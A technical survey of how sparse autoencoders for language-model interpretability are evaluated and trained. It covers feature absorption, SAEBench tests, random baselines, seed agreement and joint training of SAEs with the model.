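Suppose the model represents "mammal" as (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes pigs from other mammals as (0, 1). A token about a cow then has the hidden state (1, 0), and a token about a pig has (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs two active latents for the pig. But an SAE can do better on sparsity by changing the pig latent's direction to (0.71, 0.71):

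| Token | Hidden state | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | (1, 0) | mammal 1 | mammal 1 |
| Pig | (1, 1) | mammal 1, pig 1 | pig 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly. The encoder can produce the second pattern with the row (1, −1) for the mammal latent, which gives 1 for the cow and 0 for the pig. In the earlier merging example, the merged latent caused an error whenever one of its features occurred alone. Here the pig feature never occurs alone, because every pig is a mammal. Absorption uses one fewer active latent on every pig token and reduces the L1 penalty there, without increasing reconstruction error.

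The mammal latent now means "mammal, except pigs", and you can't see the exception from its usual activity. Someone who used it to find every mention of a mammal would miss the pigs. If the latent were for deception instead, the missed cases could be the ones that matter most.

SAEBench uses spelling to test for absorption because the correct answer is known for every token. It identifies the main latents for a concept such as "starts with S", then looks for S-words on which those latents fail wholly or partly and other latents compensate. The test covers only spelling, so a good score does not guarantee a good score for concepts such as deception.

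Comparing two SAEs on absorption is fair only if they also have the same L0 and were trained on the same amount of data. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had better absorption scores.

The language model's own ability also affects the scores. SAEBench tests that rely on labelled concepts, including absorption, gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on the much larger Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent spelling, professions and similar concepts only weakly. A poor score on a small jointly trained model may therefore mean that the model never learned the concept.

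### Removing, swapping and steering concepts

Other tests intervene on the latents. If latents separate two concepts, it should be possible to change one concept without affecting the other.

To test spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from examples in which profession and gender always go together, so that it learns to rely on both. They then set the few latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much of its gender bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they use one classifier for each of several classes, zero the latents most important for one class, and check that its classifier gets worse while the others do not. Both tests are meant to show whether a small group of latents contains all of one concept and little of any other.

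Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. On synthetic data, he built an ideal SAE with the true directions and feature strengths. With 10 latents removed, it scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 SAEs he had trained. With 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). Targeted probe perturbation scores with 10 latents removed did not correlate with how well the dictionary matched the true directions. With 50 or more removed, the score fell during training for every SAE he followed. Targeted probe perturbation is also noisy. With 50 latents removed, the average score on one widely used SAE was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a reliable comparison.

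These failures weaken some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, which had scored best on both tests. Their lead on absorption is unaffected because Chanin did not audit that test.

RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues adapted from earlier work, tests whether editing an SAE's latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. The researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a successful edit, the language model places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages success at changing the target attribute with success at preserving the others.

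RAVEL scores are reproducible enough that a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs is reliable. But copying a few important latents can change the model's answer even when many other latents carry the same concept. A good score therefore shows that an edit is possible, but the edited latents may not contain everything the model represents about the attribute. RAVEL also tends to favour an L0 above 400, far higher than most researchers use. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features because it needs a real language model.

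Steering is the simplest intervention. The researcher adds a latent's decoder direction to the hidden states while the model writes, and a judge decides whether the text has moved towards the latent's description. Unlike an interpretability score, this connects the latent to the model's behaviour. But a direction that mixes two features can still push the text towards the one in its description. Good steering also doesn't require an SAE. Chanin cites earlier work in which prompting did better than SAEs, and so did directions obtained by subtracting the average hidden states of one set of texts from those of another.

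### SAEs with random parts

If these tests measure what an SAE has learned, preventing part of it from learning should lower the scores. Korznikov and colleagues tried this on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder weights and trained only each latent's offset and decoder direction. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

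The soft-frozen SAEs came close to ordinary ones on every measure. At an L0 of 160, a soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. For BatchTopK SAEs, the interpretability scores were 0.88 for soft-frozen SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones, and on RAVEL the soft-frozen SAEs matched or beat the ordinary ones.

The soft-frozen SAEs are a less random baseline than they sound, because they could still learn a great deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was initially perpendicular to it. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

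The fully frozen baselines show more clearly which tests respond to learning. Explained variance fell to 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. RAVEL scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 with a frozen decoder and to 0.63 with a frozen encoder. Freezing the encoder also hurt interpretability badly, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7.

Freezing the decoder or encoder barely changed sparse probing scores. At an L0 of 225, BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.70 with either a trained or a frozen decoder, and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. The original version of this test is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's directions mean anything. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

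### Agreement between random seeds

If a hidden state is a sum of particular features, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

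Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents when each had 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30% when each had 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia data, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Shared latents tended to be easier to interpret, but some that appeared in only one SAE had very good descriptions. Any single SAE therefore probably misses interpretable features that an SAE trained with another seed would have learned.

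Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and higher L0, and rose with longer training. Ghosh and colleagues later found that it rises slowly. They compared BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of their latents with it, and those trained on 50 million shared 29%, although their reconstructions were already close to its own. An SAE can therefore approach its final position on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier long before its features stop changing.

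Ghosh and colleagues also summarise two responses to the seed result. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the features stay similar, even between language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they lie in small subspaces that recur. On this account, two SAEs may each have a pair of latents that span the same plane but point in different directions within it. This is less worrying than if the unshared latents were noise, but it does not help explain what an individual latent means.

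High agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds does not prove that their features are right. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, but an L1 penalty can favor the same merged latent with every seed.

Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds can easily rise for reasons other than better separation of features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small L2 penalty on the weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. They held the decoder's columns to length one, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder. Across three seeds, the proportion of live latents that the SAEs shared rose from under 2% to about 35%.

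The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 alive at an L0 of 40. Small dictionaries agree more even without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same features, but they did not train one.

They also report that the penalty doubled the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0%. Most of this gain depends on leaving out latents without a valid description. For each SAE they sampled 300 live latents, and they steered with every latent that had a valid description, using three prompts each. All 300 latents of the ordinary SAE had a valid description, but only 185 did with the penalty. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0% (72 out of 900), and chance could easily explain the difference from 6.3%.

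### What data alone can determine

The disagreement between seeds has a mathematical counterpart. Suppose two independent factors, a and b, follow the same normal distribution centred on zero. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that same distribution. Someone who sees only the data cannot tell which pair generated it, however much they collect. Locatello and colleagues showed more generally in 2019 that separating factors without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

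For SAEs, the main assumption is sparsity. If a and b are usually zero and rarely active together, most data points lie on two lines, one for each factor. The original pair then describes most points with one active value, while the rotated pair needs two, so SAE training favors the original pair. This effect weakens as the factors become less sparse.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how sparse features have to be for an SAE to separate them. In one of its examples, three features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third features mostly cancel, which leaves the hidden state (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right dictionary assigns the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the hidden state perfectly, using two active latents for three active features.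 But it assigns the second feature, which was the strongest, a lower strength than the first, which was the weakest, and it misses the third.

They proved that this problem disappears as the probability of each feature being active approaches zero, because two features are then almost never active at once. In that limit, if the SAE has as many latents as there are features, the true directions are also the only optimal dictionary, apart from their order. The proof covers a simplified SAE without offsets or an L1 penalty, and it assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. A space of n dimensions can hold at most 2n such directions, far fewer than the number of latents in the dictionaries that researchers train on real models.

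These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The TopK SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment found nearly all the directions when about 20 features were active at once. More data does not make up for missing conditions. Ghosh and colleagues proved that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions share one dictionary and that training reaches one of those solutions.

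A post-hoc SAE cannot change the sparsity of the features or the angles between them. Cui and colleagues work within this limit by changing how the SAE's loss weights different parts of the hidden state. Joint training could change the features themselves, which is the best theoretical argument for it. Only experiments can show whether it makes them sparse enough and keeps distinct features distinct.

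### Controls for comparing joint and post-hoc training

A fair comparison needs to rule out the other explanations for a better score:

- The two language models should have the same next-token loss. A model that has learned less may have fewer features to separate. If joint training raises the loss, the comparison should include an ordinary model with an equally high loss, for example a smaller one or one that stopped training earlier.
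- The SAEs should have the same L0, preferably at several values. L0 affects reconstruction, absorption and RAVEL, and the best value may differ between the two models.
- The dictionaries should be the same size, counted in live latents as well as total latents. Otherwise a penalty that kills most of a dictionary can look like one that stabilises its features.
- Researchers should freeze both language models and train new SAEs on each, with the same method and the same number of tokens. The SAE from a joint run has had the model adapt to it. If the advantage disappears with a new SAE, joint training has produced a model and an SAE that suit each other, but not hidden states that are easier to separate in general. Where a sparse bottleneck is part of the model, its own latents deserve a separate test, since they are the ones the model uses.
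- Both models should also have SAEs with frozen random parts. If joint training raises the baseline's score as much as the trained SAE's, the gain does not come from better learned features.
- Each comparison needs several seeds, for the language models as well as the SAEs. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, every seed gave a different winner on many of the tests. Decoder directions can measure agreement only between SAEs on the same language model, because two separately trained models have no common set of axes. Between models, researchers can compare which tokens the latents fire on.

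## Adding the autoencoder loss to language model training

The most direct way to make a language model adapt to an SAE is to train the two together, adding the SAE's loss to the model's. Lai and Heimersheim tried this on a very small transformer in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around January 2025. They then fitted new SAEs to the resulting model. At the same L0, these usually increased the model's loss less than SAEs fitted to an ordinary model did. The experiment measured how well a few latents can replace a hidden state, not whether each latent corresponds to one feature.

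### The combined loss

For a model with SAEs at L different places, the loss is

loss = cross-entropy + (1/L) Σᵢ wᵢ (Rᵢ/‖Xᵢ‖ + Sᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the squared reconstruction error of the i-th SAE, Sᵢ is its L1 penalty (including the L1 coefficient λ), and ‖Xᵢ‖ is the length of the hidden states at that SAE's place in the model. The weight wᵢ sets how strongly the i-th SAE influences training. Lai and Heimersheim call it the regularisation coefficient, which suggests it multiplies both terms, as written here. If it multiplied only the first term, the arguments below about gradients and scale would still hold.

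Since each block still receives the original hidden state, the cross-entropy gives the SAEs' weights no gradient. The SAEs learn only from their own losses, as they would if the language model were already trained, except that the hidden states keep changing. The model's weights learn from both the cross-entropy and the SAE losses.

An SAE's loss also affects every earlier part of the model. For example, the hidden state after the third block depends on the first three blocks and on the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first block), so the gradient of the loss of an SAE placed there reaches all of them. Lai and Heimersheim placed one SAE before the first of four blocks and one after each block, so all five SAE losses influence the embeddings, but only one influences the last block.

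### One training step

An SAE with a single latent, whose encoder row and decoder direction are both (1, 0), reconstructs the hidden state (1, 0.3) as (1, 0). The latent's value is 1, and the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. Post-hoc training can reduce this error only by changing the SAE's weights, while joint training can also change the hidden state.

The slope of the error with respect to the second coordinate is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, and leaving out the division by length, one step lowers that coordinate by 0.06, to 0.24, and the error falls to 0.058. Each further step removes a fifth of what remains, so after ten steps the coordinate is about 0.03. In practice, gradient descent updates the model's weights rather than its hidden states, so each step moves the hidden states of many tokens at once, and none moves exactly this way. But the reconstruction term always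 pulls hidden states towards vectors the dictionary can express.

The L1 penalty acts on the other coordinate. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is λ times the sum of the active latents' encoder rows, so in this example the gradient is (λ, 0). With λ = 0.2, the same step lowers the first coordinate from 1 to 0.98.

In a post-hoc SAE, the resulting shrinkage stops once the latent is λ/2 below its input x, because x itself cannot move. In joint training it can. With the latent at its best value, the reconstruction error and penalty add up to

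λ²/4 + λ(x − λ/2) = λx − λ²/4

This sum decreases as x shrinks. Below λ/2, the latent is zero and the remaining error is x², which is smallest at x = 0. Minimizing the SAE loss alone would therefore shrink the hidden state to zero.

The cross-entropy prevents this wherever the hidden state is useful. Suppose the second coordinate helps to predict the next token, and lowering it raises the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.2 per unit. The SAE loss lowers it with slope 2x₂, where x₂ is the coordinate's current value. The two balance at x₂ = 0.1, so the coordinate falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Doubling the weight w on the SAE loss moves the balance to 0.05. If the coordinate did not help prediction at all, it would fall to zero. Joint training therefore removes the least useful unreconstructed information first, and a large w removes useful information as well.

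The error can also fall without any loss of information. The SAE can learn a new latent for the second coordinate, or the model can write the same information along a direction already in the dictionary. For instance, if the model moved the 0.3 to the first coordinate, the hidden state would be (1.3, 0), which the SAE reconstructs exactly with one latent. Later layers would then have to distinguish one feature from two by the size of that latent. The reconstruction error falls whether the features become easier to tell apart, as with the new latent, or harder, as with the shared direction.

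### The scale loophole

The model can also reduce the SAE loss by making all its hidden states smaller. GPT-2, the transformer design that Lai and Heimersheim used, normalises the hidden state before each attention or MLP block by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Halving the hidden state therefore leaves the block's input unchanged. If training halved the embeddings and the output of every block, and adjusted the final layer to match, the model would make the same predictions. The squared error would fall to a quarter and the L1 penalty to a half, but the hidden states would be no easier to interpret.

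Lai and Heimersheim divide the reconstruction error by the length of the hidden states to prevent this. Multiplying every hidden state and latent value by s then gives

s²R/(s‖X‖) + sS = s(R/‖X‖ + S)

With the division, both terms change by the same factor when the hidden states shrink, so the L1 penalty no longer gets stronger relative to the reconstruction error, and the best set of active latents stays the same. Shrinking the hidden states also lowers the loss less, because halving them now halves the reconstruction term instead of quartering it.

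The reward remains, however, because the whole SAE loss is still proportional to s. The table shows how each quantity changes when all hidden states are halved.

| Quantity | After halving all hidden states |
|---|---|
| Squared error | A quarter |
| Squared error divided by length | A half |
| Squared error divided by squared length | Unchanged |
| L1 penalty | A half |
| L1 penalty divided by length | Unchanged |
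| Cross-entropy, with later normalisation | Unchanged |

The third and fifth rows close the loophole only when combined. Rescaling each hidden state to length one before it enters the SAE, as Gao and colleagues did for post-hoc SAEs, also closes it.

Dividing by length can also create a new loophole. Suppose the model adds the same large component to every hidden state, so that (1, 0.3) becomes (1, 0.3, 10). The SAE can reproduce the constant 10 with its learned offset, without using any latents, so the squared error is still 0.09. But the length grows from 1.04 to 10.05, so the error divided by length falls from 0.086 to 0.009. Normalisation would then make the informative coordinates much smaller, and later weights would have to amplify them, which limits how much the model can exploit the loophole. Dividing by the variance of the hidden states instead would remove the loophole, because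 a constant component has no variance. Another remedy is to treat the length as a fixed number when computing gradients, but that doubles the reconstruction term's pull towards smaller hidden states.

Neither loophole could easily produce a false improvement in the final results. Lai and Heimersheim compared new SAEs at equal L0 by their effect on the model's predictions. Rescaling the hidden states has the same effect on a new SAE as changing λ, which moves the SAE along the frontier without changing the frontier. The more likely harm is that the added loss partly shrinks the hidden states instead of making them simpler. Measuring the lengths of the hidden states in both kinds of model would show how much they shrank, but the post does not report those lengths.

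### The Shakespeare experiment

The language model has four layers and hidden states of 64 entries, and each token is a single character. Lai and Heimersheim trained it on the works of Shakespeare, targeting an L0 of about 10 for the five SAEs. They also trained ordinary models for the same number of steps and with the same learning rate.

They then set aside the SAEs from joint training and fitted new ones with a range of settings to both kinds of model, to measure how the loss increase changes with L0. The published curves average the results from ten independently trained pairs of models and SAEs.

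At an L0 of about 50, the jointly trained models had a smaller loss increase at all five places. Across the full range of settings, the improvement was reliable at all of them except layer 3, where joint training usually helped but occasionally gave worse results than ordinary training. Lai and Heimersheim do not explain why. They also did not study smaller regularisation coefficients, so it is unclear whether layer 3 is harder to simplify or had an unsuitable coefficient.

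An L0 of 50 is high for such a small model. The hidden state has only 64 entries, and 64 independent directions can rebuild any hidden state exactly if the coefficients can be negative, so a description with 50 active latents is hardly shorter than the hidden state. An SAE with the same L0 on Gemma-2-2B compresses far more, because that model's hidden states have 2,304 entries. The part of the curve near the training target of 10 therefore matters more for interpretation than the main comparison at 50.

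The jointly trained models also reached a slightly lower cross-entropy than the ordinary ones, which rules out the explanation that joint training made the hidden states easier to reconstruct by making the model worse. Their loss also rises less when an SAE's reconstructions are inserted, so they still predict better than the ordinary models under that condition.

Ordinary models trained on the Shakespeare text overfit, because the text is so small that training goes through it several times and the model starts to memorise passages. Lai and Heimersheim suggest that the SAE loss discourages this, but say they do not know whether models trained on larger datasets would behave the same way. A large language model usually sees most of its training text only once or a few times, so it overfits less, and adding the SAE loss might make its predictions worse.

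Reduced overfitting could also explain part of the improvement in the SAEs. Memorised details may be harder to describe with a few latents than general patterns. If so, any method that reduces memorisation could make the hidden states easier to reconstruct. Testing this would require another control, such as an ordinary model trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or stopped before it overfits. If SAEs fitted to that model did equally well, the improvement would have little to do with the SAE loss.

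The regularisation coefficients also limit what the result shows. Lai and Heimersheim chose them to make the effect of the SAE loss easy to see. They know that very large coefficients harm the language model and expect very small ones to have little effect, but they did not systematically test the range between. The experiment therefore shows an effect at one strong setting, but not how much language loss increases for a given improvement in SAE quality, which anyone training a useful model would need to know.

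### Replacing every layer at once

The usual loss increase measures the damage from inserting one SAE. Tracing a computation through the whole model requires SAEs at several layers, and their errors can build up. Lai and Heimersheim also measured the compound loss increase. They replaced the hidden states at all the SAE positions with reconstructions in a single run, then subtracted the unmodified model's cross-entropy from that run's cross-entropy. They plotted this difference against the sum of the SAEs' L0 values, so five SAEs with 50 active latents each count as 250.

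The compound increase is generally smaller or larger than the sum of the separate increases. Suppose each of five SAEs raises the loss by 0.05 on its own. Together they may raise it by less than 0.25, because an SAE at layer 3 cannot lose information that the one at layer 1 has already removed. They may also raise it by more, because each later SAE receives hidden states altered by earlier reconstructions, which may differ from anything in its training data.

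This test is also more demanding because it replaces the hidden states at every layer, so whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct is lost to the rest of the computation at that token. When only one layer is replaced, the model can still use large unreconstructed parts of the other layers' hidden states. The features from jointly trained models seemed better on this measure too, and Lai and Heimersheim conclude that they are better suited to circuit analysis, which traces how features in one layer produce features in the next. The result suggests that joint training did more than move information out of the layer one SAE reconstructs and into a neighbouring layer.

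### Why they discarded the original SAEs

A reader of the post asked what the jointly trained SAEs were like, and whether Lai and Heimersheim had discarded them because an SAE that develops together with a model might look more interpretable than it is. Lai replied that these SAEs were "actually quite good" and that he was keeping them in later experiments with Gated SAEs. He had used new SAEs for the post to show that joint training changed the model's weights.

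The improvement also appears with the new SAEs, so it must come from the hidden states themselves and not merely from the model and the original SAEs having adapted to each other.

Someone who wants to understand the jointly trained model might still prefer the original SAEs, because the model adapted to their dictionaries and fitting new SAEs takes more compute. But they would then need to check separately that the latents are interpretable, because joint training optimizes for good reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee interpretability.

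Even a new SAE is only a partly independent test, because joint training used a reconstruction error and an L1 penalty, and may favour hidden states that suit SAEs trained with the same kind of loss. Testing with TopK or JumpReLU SAEs would show whether the improvement extends to other methods. It would also be useful to check whether new SAEs trained from different seeds agree more on a jointly trained model than on an ordinary one, which the post does not report.

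### Could joint training merge features?

Lai and Heimersheim point out that their measures could improve while the model becomes less interpretable, if the model combines several features in each latent. They report seeing no evidence of this while working with the features, but they did not run a systematic test, such as an interpretability score or a search for feature absorption.

Joint training makes some kinds of merging easier. When a post-hoc SAE merges two features of a fixed model, its reconstruction is wrong whenever one of them occurs alone. A jointly trained model can avoid that error by changing how it represents the features. It could put features A and B on one direction and distinguish them by strength:

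| Features present | Separate latents | Shared latent |
|---|---|---|
| A only | A = 1, B = 0 | 1 |
| B only | A = 0, B = 1 | 2 |
| A and B | A = 1, B = 1 | 3 |

Both arrangements allow perfect reconstruction. The shared latent lowers L0 on tokens where both features occur, so it looks better on the frontier. Later layers can still distinguish the three cases by applying thresholds to the latent's value, and the cross-entropy need not rise. But anyone who reads the latent only as on or off will confuse A with B.

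The L1 penalty gives some protection, because it is higher for the shared latent's values of 1, 2 and 3 than for the separate latents' totals of 1, 1 and 2. But if the model halves the spacing, the shared values become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the penalty is lower than for separate latents in two cases and equal in the third. The three cases are then closer together and harder for later layers to distinguish, so whether the shared latent lowers the combined loss depends on how precisely those layers can read it. The scale loophole weakens the protection, because the model can keep the differences small in the SAE, where they add little to the penalty, and normalisation then makes them large again.

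Features can also share latents when a combination of latents represents a separate feature. A commenter on *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, another LessWrong post, warned that training an SAE from scratch on cross-entropy would move superposition into latents that occur together. In the commenter's example, the first latent alone means "dog", the second alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Interpreting either latent then requires checking whether the other is active.

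A TopK SAE that always allows ten active latents adds no penalty for using two of them for "bird", as long as both fit within the ten. An L1 penalty discourages this, since the penalty for "bird" is twice what it would be if "bird" had its own latent. The commenter suggested giving the SAE a fixed target, as post-hoc training does, or reducing the cross-entropy only to a chosen level, which would put less pressure on the model to pack in more meanings. The first isn't possible when the hidden states are changing during training. The second could be added to Lai and Heimersheim's method, but the language model would be weaker.

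In *Proof-of-Concept Debugger for a Small LLM*, published about two months after the first post, Lai and collaborators found latents of both sorts in the same kind of model. They built a tool that shows which SAE latents contribute to a prediction. Their model has 216,000 parameters, four layers and hidden states of 64 entries, and it also learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They don't mention adding an SAE loss to its training. Instead, they fitted end-to-end JumpReLU SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as its hidden states.

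These SAEs did very well on the usual measures, with a loss increase below 0.05 and an L0 of about 10 at every layer. But most of the latents in the project's circuits seemed to mean different things at different activation strengths. One latent in layer 3 responded to the word "my" at its 95th percentile, but at its median to the letter "y" in a word, usually after "t" or "h". Another, in layer 4, usually marked the double line break before a speaker's name when strong, and letters inside the name when moderate.

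Other latents could be interpreted only in combination. One in layer 2 fired on words that start with "p" and on words with "l" as their second letter. Another latent fired on words containing an "l". When both were active, they indicated words whose second letter is "l".

The model had apparently gone through ordinary training, so these latents are not evidence that joint training merges features. They do show that latents can have several meanings even when the loss increase is small at a low L0. The same numbers from a jointly trained model therefore wouldn't show whether joint training had merged features. The project also suggests that a better post-hoc SAE leaves little room for improvement in a model this small. An added SAE loss could lower the loss increase at L0 = 10 by at most 0.05 there, although the result can't be compared directly with the first post because the training methods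 differ and the data handling may differ too.

A character model would be convenient for measuring feature separation properly. A short program could label every position in the text for properties such as "second letter of the word is l" or "inside a speaker's name". Researchers could then check, for both kinds of model, whether one latent tracks each property at every strength and whether it misses particular cases. They wouldn't have to rely on a language model's descriptions of the latents, and character models are small enough to train many times.

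### Cost and scale

Training SAEs alongside a model adds a large amount of computation. In the GPT-2 design, a layer with hidden states of n entries has about 12n² weights in its attention and MLP blocks. An SAE with m latents has about 2nm weights in its encoder and decoder. The two counts are equal when m = 6n, but researchers often use many more latents than that. When m = 32n, the SAE has more than five times as many weights as the layer.

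Post-hoc training needs SAEs of the same size, but researchers can train them on a fraction of the text and only at the layers that interest them. In joint training, the SAEs normally run throughout the model's training, and their gradients have to pass back into the model. Smaller dictionaries or occasional SAE updates would reduce the computation, but might also weaken the effect. Lai and Heimersheim consider the method computationally impractical unless being able to decompose the model is the top priority. As a next step, they suggest fine-tuning GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) instead of training a model from scratch.

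In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) cite one other example of training the SAE and the language model concurrently, a 2024 project by Lai and Huang called *GPT-2 Circuits*. They describe both works as limited to toy settings. The code repository that Lai and Heimersheim used is also called *GPT-2 Circuits*, so the two citations probably refer to closely related work and should not count as independent confirmation.

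As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the Shakespeare result, or a larger run that trains a language model and its SAEs together from scratch with an added SAE loss. A small experiment under another name could have been missed. The evidence for this form of joint training therefore comes mostly from one model design and one small dataset.

### Later work that brings SAEs into training

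The closest later experiment, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), starts from a language model and SAEs that are already trained. It fine-tunes the SAEs with an orthogonality penalty, which discourages their feature directions from overlapping, while the language model adapts through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. The aim is to let researchers change one feature without disturbing others. If two directions are perpendicular, moving a hidden state along one doesn't change its dot product with the other.

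To test interpretability, the researchers took 2,000 active features from each fine-tuned SAE. For each feature, they used Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct to describe the common theme of 20 passages that activated the feature, then to choose which of five passages matched the description. Its accuracy was between 37% and 47%, compared with 20% for guessing. The differences between penalty strengths were not statistically significant.

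This suggests that reducing overlap does not make features much easier to describe, though the test is too coarse to rule out a modest change in either direction. The features the researchers discuss kept the same position in the dictionary at every penalty strength. They conclude that the penalty changed the angles between features but not the concepts. This is reasonable for fine-tuning, since all the SAEs start with the same features. A model trained from scratch with such a penalty has no existing features to preserve and could develop different ones.

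Making the latents' directions perpendicular also isn't enough to separate features. The shared latent in the table above could be perpendicular to every other latent and still represent both A and B. An orthogonality penalty addresses interference between latents but doesn't separate features that share a latent.

Other recent methods use SAEs to improve a model's performance. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) train a new language model to predict concepts from an already trained SAE during pretraining. The model mixes the predicted concepts into its hidden states. It learned more from the same amount of text than a model trained only to predict the next token, but this does not show that its hidden states are easier to separate into features.

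*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) also trains the SAEs first, on 200,000 hospital notes, before fine-tuning clinical language models to make predictions. Its tests of different layers and dictionary sizes compare predictive accuracy but don't measure how well the features are separated. Every reported run uses the same random seed, so the tests don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

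The experiments that followed the Shakespeare post have mostly avoided its most compute-intensive step by starting with a trained SAE, a trained model or both. Chen, Engels and Tegmark's method uses less compute and adapts the model to a frozen SAE. When they published it, Lai called it more practical, but he thought there was still no method that let the SAE's features and the model's weights "inform each other" without freezing either.

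## Adapting a language model to an autoencoder already trained

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) placed a frozen SAE inside a language model and trained small additions to the model's weights so that the SAE's errors harmed the model's predictions less. On Google's Gemma 2 models, this removed 30 to 55% of the increase in loss caused by inserting the SAE. In those tests they changed only the layers after the SAE, so every latent still fired on exactly the same tokens, and the improvement came from how the model used the latents.

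### Low-rank adapters around a frozen SAE

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. They freeze each weight matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices to it. For an input x, the output Wx becomes

Wx + ABx

If W has d rows and d columns, A is d by r and B is r by d, where r is the adapter's rank. For d = 2,304, the width of Gemma-2-2B's hidden states, W has about 5.3 million weights and a rank-16 adapter has about 74,000. Training changes only A and B, and the adapter can alter W's output along only r directions.

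Chen and colleagues added adapters to the attention and MLP blocks of every layer they wanted to change. They then inserted the frozen SAE after one layer, so later layers received the reconstruction instead of the hidden state. The training loss was the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical.

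Training on ordinary cross-entropy would have made the result harder to interpret, because the adapters could have lowered the loss by learning more about the training text. With KL divergence, the loss is lowest when the adapters restore the original model's predictions.

Adapters after the SAE can correct only some of its errors. Suppose an SAE shrinks the first coordinate of every hidden state to 80% of its true value and drops the second. If a later layer's weight on the first coordinate is 1, a rank-1 adapter can cancel the shrinkage exactly by raising that weight to 1.25. If the second coordinate is usually half the first, the layer can also estimate it from the first. But if the second coordinate varies independently, the later layers cannot recover it from the same token's reconstruction.

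### Which layers can change

A latent in a JumpReLU SAE fires when its raw encoder output exceeds a fixed threshold, so L0 depends on the hidden states. If adapters could change the layers before the SAE, they could reduce the damage by activating more latents. For example, if the offsets were zero, making the hidden state 20% longer would raise a latent's raw output from 0.45 to 0.54, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. The KL loss has no sparsity term to discourage this. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted only the layers after JumpReLU SAEs. They could adapt every layer with TopK SAEs, because their L0 is fixed at k.

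Another limit of adapting only later layers is that it can improve only measures that depend on those layers, such as the loss increase, steering and RAVEL. The SAE and the hidden states that enter it are unchanged, so automated interpretability scores, sparse probing scores and the cases that a latent misses through absorption must stay the same.

### Results on Gemma Scope

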